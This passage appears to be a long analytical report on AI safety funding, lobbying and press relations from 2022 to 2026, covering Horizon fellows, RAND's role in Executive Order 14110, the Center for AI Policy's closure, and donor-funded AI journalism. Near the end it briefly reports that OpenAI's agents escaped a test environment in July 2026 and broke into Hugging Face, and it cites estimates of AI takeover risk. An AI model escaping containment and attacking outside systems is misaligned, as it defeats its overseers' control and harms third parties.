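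Horizon says it does not select fellows for their views, but Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A donor can influence which ideas reach Congress by recruiting people who already take those risks seriously, without having to instruct them.

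David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows, which remains difficult. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give without appearing in the recipient's records, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

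Critics have not shown that a fellow changed a bill to suit a funder. Only the offices could easily settle the matter, and they have said little. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. Offices are short of expertise, so banning outside funding would probably leave them more dependent on company lobbyists. Publishing each fellow's original funders and the bills they work on would deal with much of the problem with little downside.

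### RAND and Executive Order 14110

In 2022 Matheny left the White House to become chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked alongside Matheny in the White House, emailed around a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later confirmed the email and said the document was not final. Alstott also testified to a Senate panel in September. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

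President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft it, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. Politico linked RAND in particular to the order's reporting requirements for the most powerful models.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training such a model, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. These duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and about a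 month at 40% of that speed.

Politico's sources are better evidence of influence than a resemblance between RAND's proposals and the final order would be, but they don't show who wrote which provision. Buchanan and other White House staff were also working on AI policy, and leading companies had promised in July 2023 to have their models tested for safety. RAND's spokesperson had told Politico for its October article that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's work. The order also did much less than Alstott had proposed, since it required developers to report but not to obtain a licence. Biden would probably have needed Congress to create a licensing system. He based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

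Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but had not finished it. The AI Safety Institute, which the department had created after the order, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety. California legislators reused the 10²⁶ figure, so some of the technical work stayed in use after the order was revoked.

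The chip controls lasted longer than the reporting duties, although a president could have withdrawn the controls too. They rested on a 2018 export control law, and many politicians in both parties wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The reporting duties had no comparable support among Republicans and came from an executive order, which the next president could easily cancel.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

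The British government hired technical experts faster than Washington did. In 2023 it gave a new AI taskforce £100 million and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute still tests the most capable models, but companies give it access voluntarily.

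AI safety researchers had excellent access to the British government in this period. Politico's October article said that researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement closely aligned with Open Philanthropy, largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. It won the election, but by October 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

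In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of international competition as possible reasons for politicians' declining interest. Whittlestone, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends developing blueprints for regulation that is not yet politically possible, so that they are ready if an AI accident or a striking new capability revives interest. Britain's institute could supply much of the technical knowledge for such a law, but ministers would still have to decide it was worth the parliamentary time and the opposition from industry.

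The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which later became law, in April 2021. The draft mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and other groups, including the think tank The Future Society, argued that the law should cover the models themselves, because otherwise a small company using someone else's model could be responsible for problems that only the developer could fix.

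The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that argument much easier to win. It also makes the groups' influence hard to measure, because lawmakers would have noticed general-purpose AI without them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Companies, including the French developer Mistral, also lobbied against strict rules. In December negotiators agreed to keep binding duties, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

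The duties began to apply in August 2025. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had led the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, which gave both safety groups and companies a second chance to influence the details after the law had passed. Most leading developers signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to its models in Europe.

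## The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025, and the dispute over research and advocacy

Four volunteers started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to lobby Congress openly for binding safety rules. At the time, the largest AI safety donors were still paying mainly for research and fellowships. CAIP closed in 2025 after failing to raise the $1.6 million a year it needed. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed donors for funding, in his view, too much research and too little advocacy. Others thought CAIP itself was partly to blame. Nearly everything outsiders know about the group comes from its own staff, and outsiders can check only some of it.

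### A ten-person lobby

None of the four volunteers had worked in politics. They chose the 501(c)(4) form, which allowed unlimited lobbying. CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team soon left. Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, had joined to write legislation but also ended up running the organisation, hiring its staff and writing its grant applications. CAIP reached its full size of ten only in January 2025 and averaged about six full-time staff over its life. By the end, its lobbying team included a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former adviser to a Democratic congresswoman.

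CAIP published a complete model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. It would have required private audits of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found an audit inadequate. The largest data centres would have to identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. People harmed in an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage could sue together. The government would also get limited emergency powers. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on a government agency.

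Green-Lowe would have preferred stronger measures if Congress had been willing to consider them. He reports that when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers stared blankly and soon ended the meeting. When it proposed audits, they invited CAIP back, sometimes to see more senior staff.

### How CAIP tried to earn trust

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays from 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that a typical staffer can give each AI proposal 20 to 30 minutes a year. He assumed that she works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology has 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if outside groups are promoting 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour. He then lowered that figure to allow for interruptions.

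These are guesses, and no office divides its time so evenly. CAIP aimed to meet staffers for half an hour every quarter, or two hours a year, which is more than the estimate. Staffers who accepted those meetings were evidently giving AI more than an average share of their time. The estimate probably fits the offices that CAIP had not yet reached.

To reach staffers, CAIP held briefings on subjects they already cared about, such as AI in music, education or national security. It also ran happy hours where staffers could meet researchers. Green-Lowe found that press coverage made offices more willing to meet, so his staff built relationships with reporters too.

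One of the most common questions in these meetings was what some other group thought of CAIP's policy. Offices prefer bills that have a chance of passing, so CAIP kept in touch with the music industry, open-source developers and campaigners on AI ethics, even when they disagreed with it. Offices also asked which part of the public CAIP represented. Partly to have an answer, CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill in February 2025 to demonstrate AI risks.

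CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills that others had written. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies selling synthetic DNA to vet their customers. He worried that when experts don't endorse a bill like this, Congress concludes that the risk is unimportant.

Green-Lowe did not expect the Responsible AI Act to pass soon. The plan was to have a finished bill and friendly staffers ready when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act. He believes safety advocates wasted such an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the advocates had no concrete policy and no network to promote one.

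### What CAIP achieved

CAIP's records mix outputs, meaning the work it did, with outcomes, meaning changes in what other people did.

| CAIP's claim | Output or outcome | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 406 congressional meetings | Output | Only with help from CAIP's staff or the offices |
| 20 events | Output | Mostly |
| 46 pieces of earned media | Output | Yes |
| Two editions of a model bill | Output | Yes |
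| 15 proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills | Output | Only with help from CAIP's staff or the offices |
| Three sponsors quoted its endorsement in press releases | Outcome | Yes |
| Three offices accepted its edits to their bills | Outcome | No, because CAIP would not name the offices |
| A congressman's letter to AI companies echoed its candidate survey | Possible outcome | The wording, but not the reason for it |

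The accepted edits are the best evidence of influence. Green-Lowe says they strengthened a safety office's powers, protected its officials' financial independence, or gave new powers to an agency able to use them. He didn't name the offices that accepted the edits because doing so would have seriously breached Washington's customs. That is a good reason, but it leaves readers with only his word. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

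CAIP's 406 meetings with congressional offices are less impressive than they look. CAIP said it met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, but meeting all 535 members' offices that often would take 2,140 meetings a year. CAIP held most of its meetings in its second year, enough to see about 100 offices each quarter. It was probably concentrating on the offices most active on AI, where research on lobbying suggests that free help does the most good.

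Green-Lowe also credits CAIP with improving how the press portrayed AI safety advocates. A former CAIP staff member repeats this claim in an account written after the closure, but he also found another explanation fairly convincing. Reporters may have shifted their suspicion to AI companies once it became clear that industry had more power in Washington than safety groups did. He said nobody really knows whether CAIP made a difference.

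### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's larger complaint is that AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, when it should have more advocates than researchers. He sorted the staff of US organisations by job title, using their websites and LinkedIn, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out CAIP because he expected its staff to lose their jobs. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

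Green-Lowe did not publish the list behind the count, and job titles are a rough guide to what people do. RAND's Jeff Alstott, who shared his licensing plan with congressional staffers, would probably count as a researcher. Green-Lowe allowed for such people by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as specialists. That adjustment still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. The imbalance is probably real, although the ratio depends heavily on how one classifies organisations such as RAND and CSET.

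It is harder to say whether the ratio is wrong. Green-Lowe compares research to surveying on a building site. A crew of 1,000 can keep one surveyor busy, but two builders would be foolish to have one of them survey full-time. He thinks policy research is similarly useful only through the advocates who use it, so he sees little value in the 200th study of AI risk when only about 60 advocates can use it.

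But others besides advocates use research, including agencies, companies, standards bodies and foreign governments. Some researchers also take their knowledge into government themselves, as several CSET staff did. His criticism is more persuasive when he applies it to papers that make no specific recommendations. He mentions a 73-page RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mainly calls for more research and gives officials little to act on.

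Green-Lowe also lists eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers proposed but nobody turned into usable text and promoted. Researchers suggested in 2020 that AI companies commit in advance to sharing any extraordinary profits, but he could find no draft of the clause a company would put in its charter. A 2021 proposal would let companies agree on safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution, but nobody had written the waiver for the Justice Department to sign. The list also includes a crisis hotline with China and compulsory insurance for AI developers.

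These ideas still need a good deal of practical research. Before Congress could require insurance, somebody would have to work out how much cover a developer needs, which harms it should include and whether insurers could pay a very large claim. For chip monitoring, somebody would have to estimate the cost of building tracking features into the hardware. An extra lobbyist could not settle these questions. The list therefore supports moving researchers into drafting and applied work more than it supports replacing them with advocates.

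Green-Lowe partly agrees, since he urges researchers to write bills. His own experience shows why this helps. Staffers kept asking which department should house CAIP's proposed office, so his team asked people at NIST, the federal standards agency, and learned that the agency's staff did not want to enforce anything. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. He also praises the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse memo for specifying a budget, staff numbers and an agency, details that would let legislative counsel turn it into a bill.

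Green-Lowe says the field lacks a process for comparing ideas, choosing a few, drafting them and then promoting them. Individual groups do parts of this work, but he knew of no organisation that did all of it for the field. This is his most useful point, and it holds whether or not the right ratio is three to one.

### Would more advocacy help?

Green-Lowe describes the value of governance work roughly as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing. The formula also implies that when a policy would do harm, Q is negative and stronger advocacy makes the result worse.

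Open Philanthropy had worried about this in 2020, and in 2023 one of its senior staff would say only that he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe replies that this caution was out of date by 2025. Since federal law required almost nothing of AI developers, he thinks nearly any rule making them get a second opinion before releasing a very expensive model would help. He estimates that CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. These estimates come from a group promoting the policies, and they leave out some harms that critics fear, such as a badly designed rule that Congress never fixes.

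Green-Lowe argues for lobbying Congress instead of the White House or the states on the grounds that Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Two months after he wrote this, Congress repealed much of the 2022 climate law. Legislation is still harder to undo than an executive order, but it is less permanent than Green-Lowe and his critics expected.

He also argues that more money for advocates must raise a bill's chance of passing, even though many campaigns fail through bad luck. But a donor choosing between advocacy and research needs to know how large that effect is, and nobody has measured it for AI safety. Environmental groups' best-funded legislative campaign did not get a Senate vote in 2010.

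Some critics fear that early lobbying will only alert the industry. Green-Lowe answers that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so they would notice any serious bill. Green-Lowe concedes that counting lobbyists is a poor measure of influence, but the count is enough here because only one lobbyist has to notice.

Partisanship is a more serious danger. Green-Lowe thinks four hours of training per person can remove most of that danger, for instance by teaching advocates to stop comparing AI to global warming or COVID. He also recommends hiring from both parties and endorsing only bills with sponsors from both.

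Even well-trained advocates cannot control which party adopts their cause. A reader of Green-Lowe's essays pointed out that safety advocates had offered technical, nonpartisan proposals to the Biden administration, and that Republicans turned against the ideas simply because Biden adopted some of them. Green-Lowe responded that advocates should not have pursued an executive order, which cannot have Republican co-sponsors. He said that Republican staffers he met in 2025 were still open to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

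His last argument is that legislation takes time. He estimates that even a very popular bill introduced in May 2025 would not produce working rules until about October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, companies might not have to change their behaviour until 2030. This timetable gives people who expect very dangerous AI before then good reason to start early, but it also makes a federal law a less promising way to deal with the earliest risks.

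### Why donors stopped paying

In 2024 several donors wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. At the time, Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year. He expanded on the assumption that money would stay easy to find. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, enough to operate until the end of the month.

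Green-Lowe lists eight funders that turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some told him that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety, and others said they had better options or had heard unfavourable reports. He says none offered a specific criticism of CAIP's work. In replies to readers, he attributes much of the decline to a co-founder who lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and to funders who gave that too much weight.

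He believes funders lacked both political expertise and formal criteria for judging grants. By his count, the major funders' grantmaking teams had about four people from academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate. Readers suggested other motives. Politico's 2023 reporting on AI safety money may have made donors wary of federal lobbying, and some donors had investments in AI companies or close ties to people who did. Nobody produced evidence that either factor determined the funders' decisions about CAIP, and Jaan Tallinn had supported CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

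When the former staff member began his own account, he believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. One of them had become less hopeful about Congress, was unenthusiastic about the team and felt unsuited to advocacy.

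He still holds funders partly responsible. They expected advocacy groups to have outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress, and few groups did. Beginners could rarely get that experience because hardly anyone would fund them while they learned. He accepts that advocacy deserves a higher bar than research, since a bad advocate can make enemies and the usual harm from a bad paper is wasted money.

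His account is more convincing because it explains why donors rejected CAIP while continuing to support other groups. Open Philanthropy gave large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that pursued more moderate bills. This doesn't prove that CAIP was badly run, since funders may have preferred the moderate agenda. They had little reason to criticise a struggling group in public, but their silence left CAIP unable to correct its faults, and other donors had to guess what the large funders knew.

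The former staff member also estimated how much AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. His best guess was 2.5% of about $800 million a year, or $20 million. He thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15% and total spending from $400 million to $2 billion, so the sum could be between $4 million and $300 million. Advocacy probably receives a small share, but the often-repeated figure of under 3% is very uncertain.

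### The tax problem and the cost of closing

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $100,000 gift to a research charity costs $65,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) like CAIP costs the full $100,000. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes also avoid such groups or cannot easily support them. The former staff member estimated very roughly that these sources supply 38% of US giving.

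These rules push donors towards research even when they have no preference for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP, announced in 2025 that it would place limits on its grants to 501(c)(4)s. CAIP was trying to set up a partner charity that could take tax-deductible gifts, and one donor had pledged money for it, but the tax authorities had not yet approved it. A group that expects to need both legal forms is better off creating them before money runs short.

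Green-Lowe did not think CAIP could survive by shrinking. Its two lobbyists had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed colleagues to answer questions about policy, technology and public support. Congressional offices had noticed when those jobs were empty. Experienced Washington staff also wanted more security than a six- or twelve-month grant could provide.

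When CAIP closed, its bill, the Responsible AI Act, stayed available, and a staff member collected its internal documents for any successor. The working relationships were harder to save. Staffers who trusted a CAIP lobbyist did not automatically trust the next group, and the lobbyist might well leave AI policy. CAIP had also submitted 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and somebody would have had to keep pressing for them with the offices that had invited them. That former staff member knew of no other advocacy group still developing a bill as ambitious as CAIP's.

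### The argument in 2026

By 2026 more people in AI safety had come to share Green-Lowe's view. In a February survey at a summit on existential security, AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. That summer the head of a French AI safety think tank argued that the main shortage was political will. Companies were not adopting even the cheap precautions that researchers had worked out, he wrote, and most senior policymakers he met did not understand the basic risks. He acknowledged that he runs the kind of organisation he wants donors to support.

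He counted about 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. By his standard, only about three fully grasped the problem. He claimed that the number was doubling every five and a half months, but growth from about five to 40 in three and a half years is closer to one doubling a year. In arguing for advocacy, he repeated Green-Lowe's 2025 ratio of researchers to advocates without a new count.

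To show what political will might achieve, the think tank's head cited a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the chance of an AI takeover was about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was and 7% under a strong international agreement. He changed the second figure to 19% after Greenblatt told him that he now expected a much smaller reduction. Either figure implies that politics matters enormously, but both are personal judgements, and they don't show that paying for more meetings would make an agreement more likely.

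A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying agreed with the call for more advocacy but defended research into which messages persuade which audiences. Companies do this research, he wrote, and safety groups need it too because some messages put people off. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field excluded the public by design and for years relied on private conversations among researchers, executives and policymakers. CAIP had begun to recruit students and professional associations and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in autumn 2025, but it closed before then.

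CAIP had kept its bill ready for an alarming but limited incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One reader of the think tank head's essay advised people to phone their representatives, mention the attack and ask for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then CAIP's lobbyists, who might have brought the representatives a complete bill, had been gone for about a year.

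## Relations with the press, 2023 to 2026

The Center for AI Policy courted reporters because its staff found that congressional offices agreed to meetings more readily after press coverage. Other AI safety groups had the same reason to want coverage, and between 2023 and 2026 they got much more of it. Reporters also began to investigate these groups' funding, and the groups' donors began to fund journalism.

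### What reporters and sources give each other

A press relationship is an informal exchange of help. Suppose an AI company publishes a 200-page safety report at 4 p.m., and a reporter has to file her story by 6. She calls a researcher, who explains that one alarming figure is a year old and another is new, and puts her in touch with an expert who disagrees with him. They talk "on background", so she may use what he tells her but not name him. He gets no publicity, but he has saved her from a mistake, so she will probably call him again. If he exaggerates, or doesn't call back until the next morning, after her deadline, she will try someone else next time.

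In *Why talk to journalists*, a reporter finds sources' motives puzzling because some sources share information that harms their own interests. The reporter still tries to work out what sources want, because knowing this helps keep them interested. A safety group's motive is easy to guess, so reporters will discount what it tells them unless they can check it. Accurate facts are therefore usually more useful to the group than a good slogan.

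An article that quotes a group makes aides more willing to meet it, but coverage of AI can also help groups the articles never mention. If reporters in a senator's home state start asking him about AI, his office needs an answer quickly and looks for someone who can supply it.

### Politico and the billionaires

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives from leading AI companies signed it. The two texts gave reporters famous signatories and a frightening claim to write about, and made AI risk front-page news with few resources.

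Dustin Moskovitz also signed the May statement. That October, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which he financed, had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. This grant and the article's findings about Senate fellowships made the funding of AI safety a news subject in its own right.

Most of the critics Politico quoted came from outside industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on extinction "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress would pay attention to AI only once, and to the wrong problem. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who opposed licensing, said the groups concerned with present harms, such as bias and threats to privacy, could not match the network's money and coordination.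 Several of those groups had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, with Senator Cory Booker.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. This denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that Open Philanthropy selected the first cohort, unless he meant that its consultants did the work. He also said that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that it was "misguided" to suspect a financial motive. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he funded nonprofits, to make advanced AI safer. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowships did not exist to pursue particular policies. OpenAI declined to comment on its ties to Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic would not comment on the record.

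Politico had good evidence for the payments and the job placements, which nobody named in the article seriously disputed, but much less evidence that the donors wanted to help AI companies. The story still did the kind of damage Bourdieu described, because experts are less persuasive once everyone can see who pays them. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported for Semafor that Politico's stories had bothered Open Philanthropy. The funder hired more experienced political communications staff in 2025, around the time it became Coefficient Giving.

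### Donors pay for journalism

By then Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that pays reporters to cover AI. Its main programme resembles the congressional fellowships. According to Tarbell's *Fellowship*, fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 if they are senior. It placed seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and NBC News.

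Tarbell also makes grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual reporting projects (Otoibhi, *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*). In October 2026 it announced a much larger programme, which aims to give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Tarbell wants coverage of AI companies, lobbying and campaign money, and also of what AI could achieve.

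Some of this reporting has continued after the grants ended. The newsletter Understanding AI hired its Tarbell-funded reporter, Kai Williams, and told readers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their subscriptions would now pay his salary.

Tarbell publishes Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy. A fundraising profile, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes its intended readers as "key decision-makers", so Transformer could reach a congressional aide without coverage from another outlet. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and claims editorial independence from all its funders.

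The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Tarbell refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, which makes its money easier to trace than Horizon's. But several of its donors also fund organisations that its reporters cover, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI laws.

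Tarbell's main safeguard is that the host newsroom's editors assign and edit a fellow's work. Its director, Cillian Crosson, says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their opinions. These rules should prevent a donor from ordering a story, but they can't remove the influence that comes from choosing which reporters to train and which subjects to fund, a problem that also affects the congressional fellowships.

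### Did the money change the stories?

In autumn 2025 Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI was using legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's funding, not the story's accuracy. Tarbell was paying the reporter, and the institute helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

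OpenAI had a point, since NBC should have told readers about the connection from the beginning, but the connection did not make the story wrong. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said the funder had no part in coverage decisions. Semafor had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but advised editors to be wary of accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

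The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* was the most direct attempt to look for bias. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. It acknowledged that a few of the stories were positive.

Their list of negative stories covers deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. Many of these are the present harms that Raji and Venkatasubramanian accused Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting. The review also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that Tarbell changed the coverage. Nobody appears to have compared fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, or with an outlet's coverage before its fellow arrived.

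The case that donors increased the amount of AI coverage is stronger. NBC News announced major layoffs a month after its fellow started, so it probably would not have paid for the post itself. More reporters on a subject usually means more stories about it, including some that help safety groups. Donors can therefore affect how much the press covers AI without influencing what any article concludes.

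The Examiner returned to the subject on 17 September 2026 with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned of AI's possible harms. The obvious link is Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. He has promised to give away any profit, which weakens the suggestion that he pays for frightening stories to enrich himself, but Anthropic could still gain from coverage that leads to rules it favours.

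A dispute in November 2026 shows why readers need to know about that link. Transformer's editor called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang did so three days later and returned before the end of the month. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) pointed out that *Machine Gods* had devoted five of its first 11 episodes to the affair, and that Transformer's article carried no note about its funding. The number of episodes proves little, because the Wall Street Journal had made the story national news. Transformer had promised to disclose its funding when it covered its own funders, and Nvidia was not one. But Anthropic had lobbied for limits on chip sales to China that would cost Nvidia business, so a sentence about Moskovitz's investment would have been useful.

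Other interested parties besides Tarbell also pay for journalism. In July 2026, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million and another $3 million in technology credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). That September, it announced work with two journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026). The Pulitzer Center also pays for AI reporting but emphasises different risks. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it criticised large technology companies for promoting "extinction narratives" and offered nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate current harms.

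Safety groups have also tried to reach the public without going through reporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 some were backing videos by online creators. A group has more control over a video it pays for than over a news article, but viewers have more reason to distrust the video.

### A break-in and a resignation

Some safety groups were ready to respond when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. According to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development within a week of OpenAI disclosing the attack. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

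On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had joined Anthropic months earlier, announced his resignation on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread received more than 170 million views, and 27 members of Congress reposted it.

Coxon had clearly prepared the announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted it. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) found that three well-known AI safety advocates reposted him within 15 minutes. He told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation before posting but had asked about ten people in a group chat to help spread the message, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower'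 Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

The next day a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he replied, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, later reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been trying to book an interview for him that same day. The firm also works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety nonprofit. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

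If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's answer to Fox was misleading. But the email it obtained dates from the day after his announcement, so it doesn't show that the firm planned his resignation. Pirate Wires also doesn't challenge his claims about AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes. Companies routinely time exclusive interviews to their announcements. A publicist can arrange an interview but has little control over whether millions of people share it.

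The Stanford Review goes much further, accusing effective altruists of using the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated campaign to slow AI development. Its evidence is largely shared donors, former jobs, forum accounts and personal relationships. These connections show that many of the people involved knew one another, but not that anyone directed them. Much of what the newspaper describes is ordinary political capital, which lets people organise a letter in a week.

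Even so, the secrecy did harm, because it gave Coxon's opponents a story about a hidden campaign. He could have said on Fox that people were helping him with interviews, and few viewers would have minded. In late November, Wilcox (2026) was still using the story, together with Moskovitz's support for Tarbell, to argue against AI regulation in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*.

### Concern, salience and who got the meetings

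According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Democrats in Congress were loudly demanding new AI rules within days of Coxon's resignation. Anthropic added to the alarm that week by announcing that it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons.

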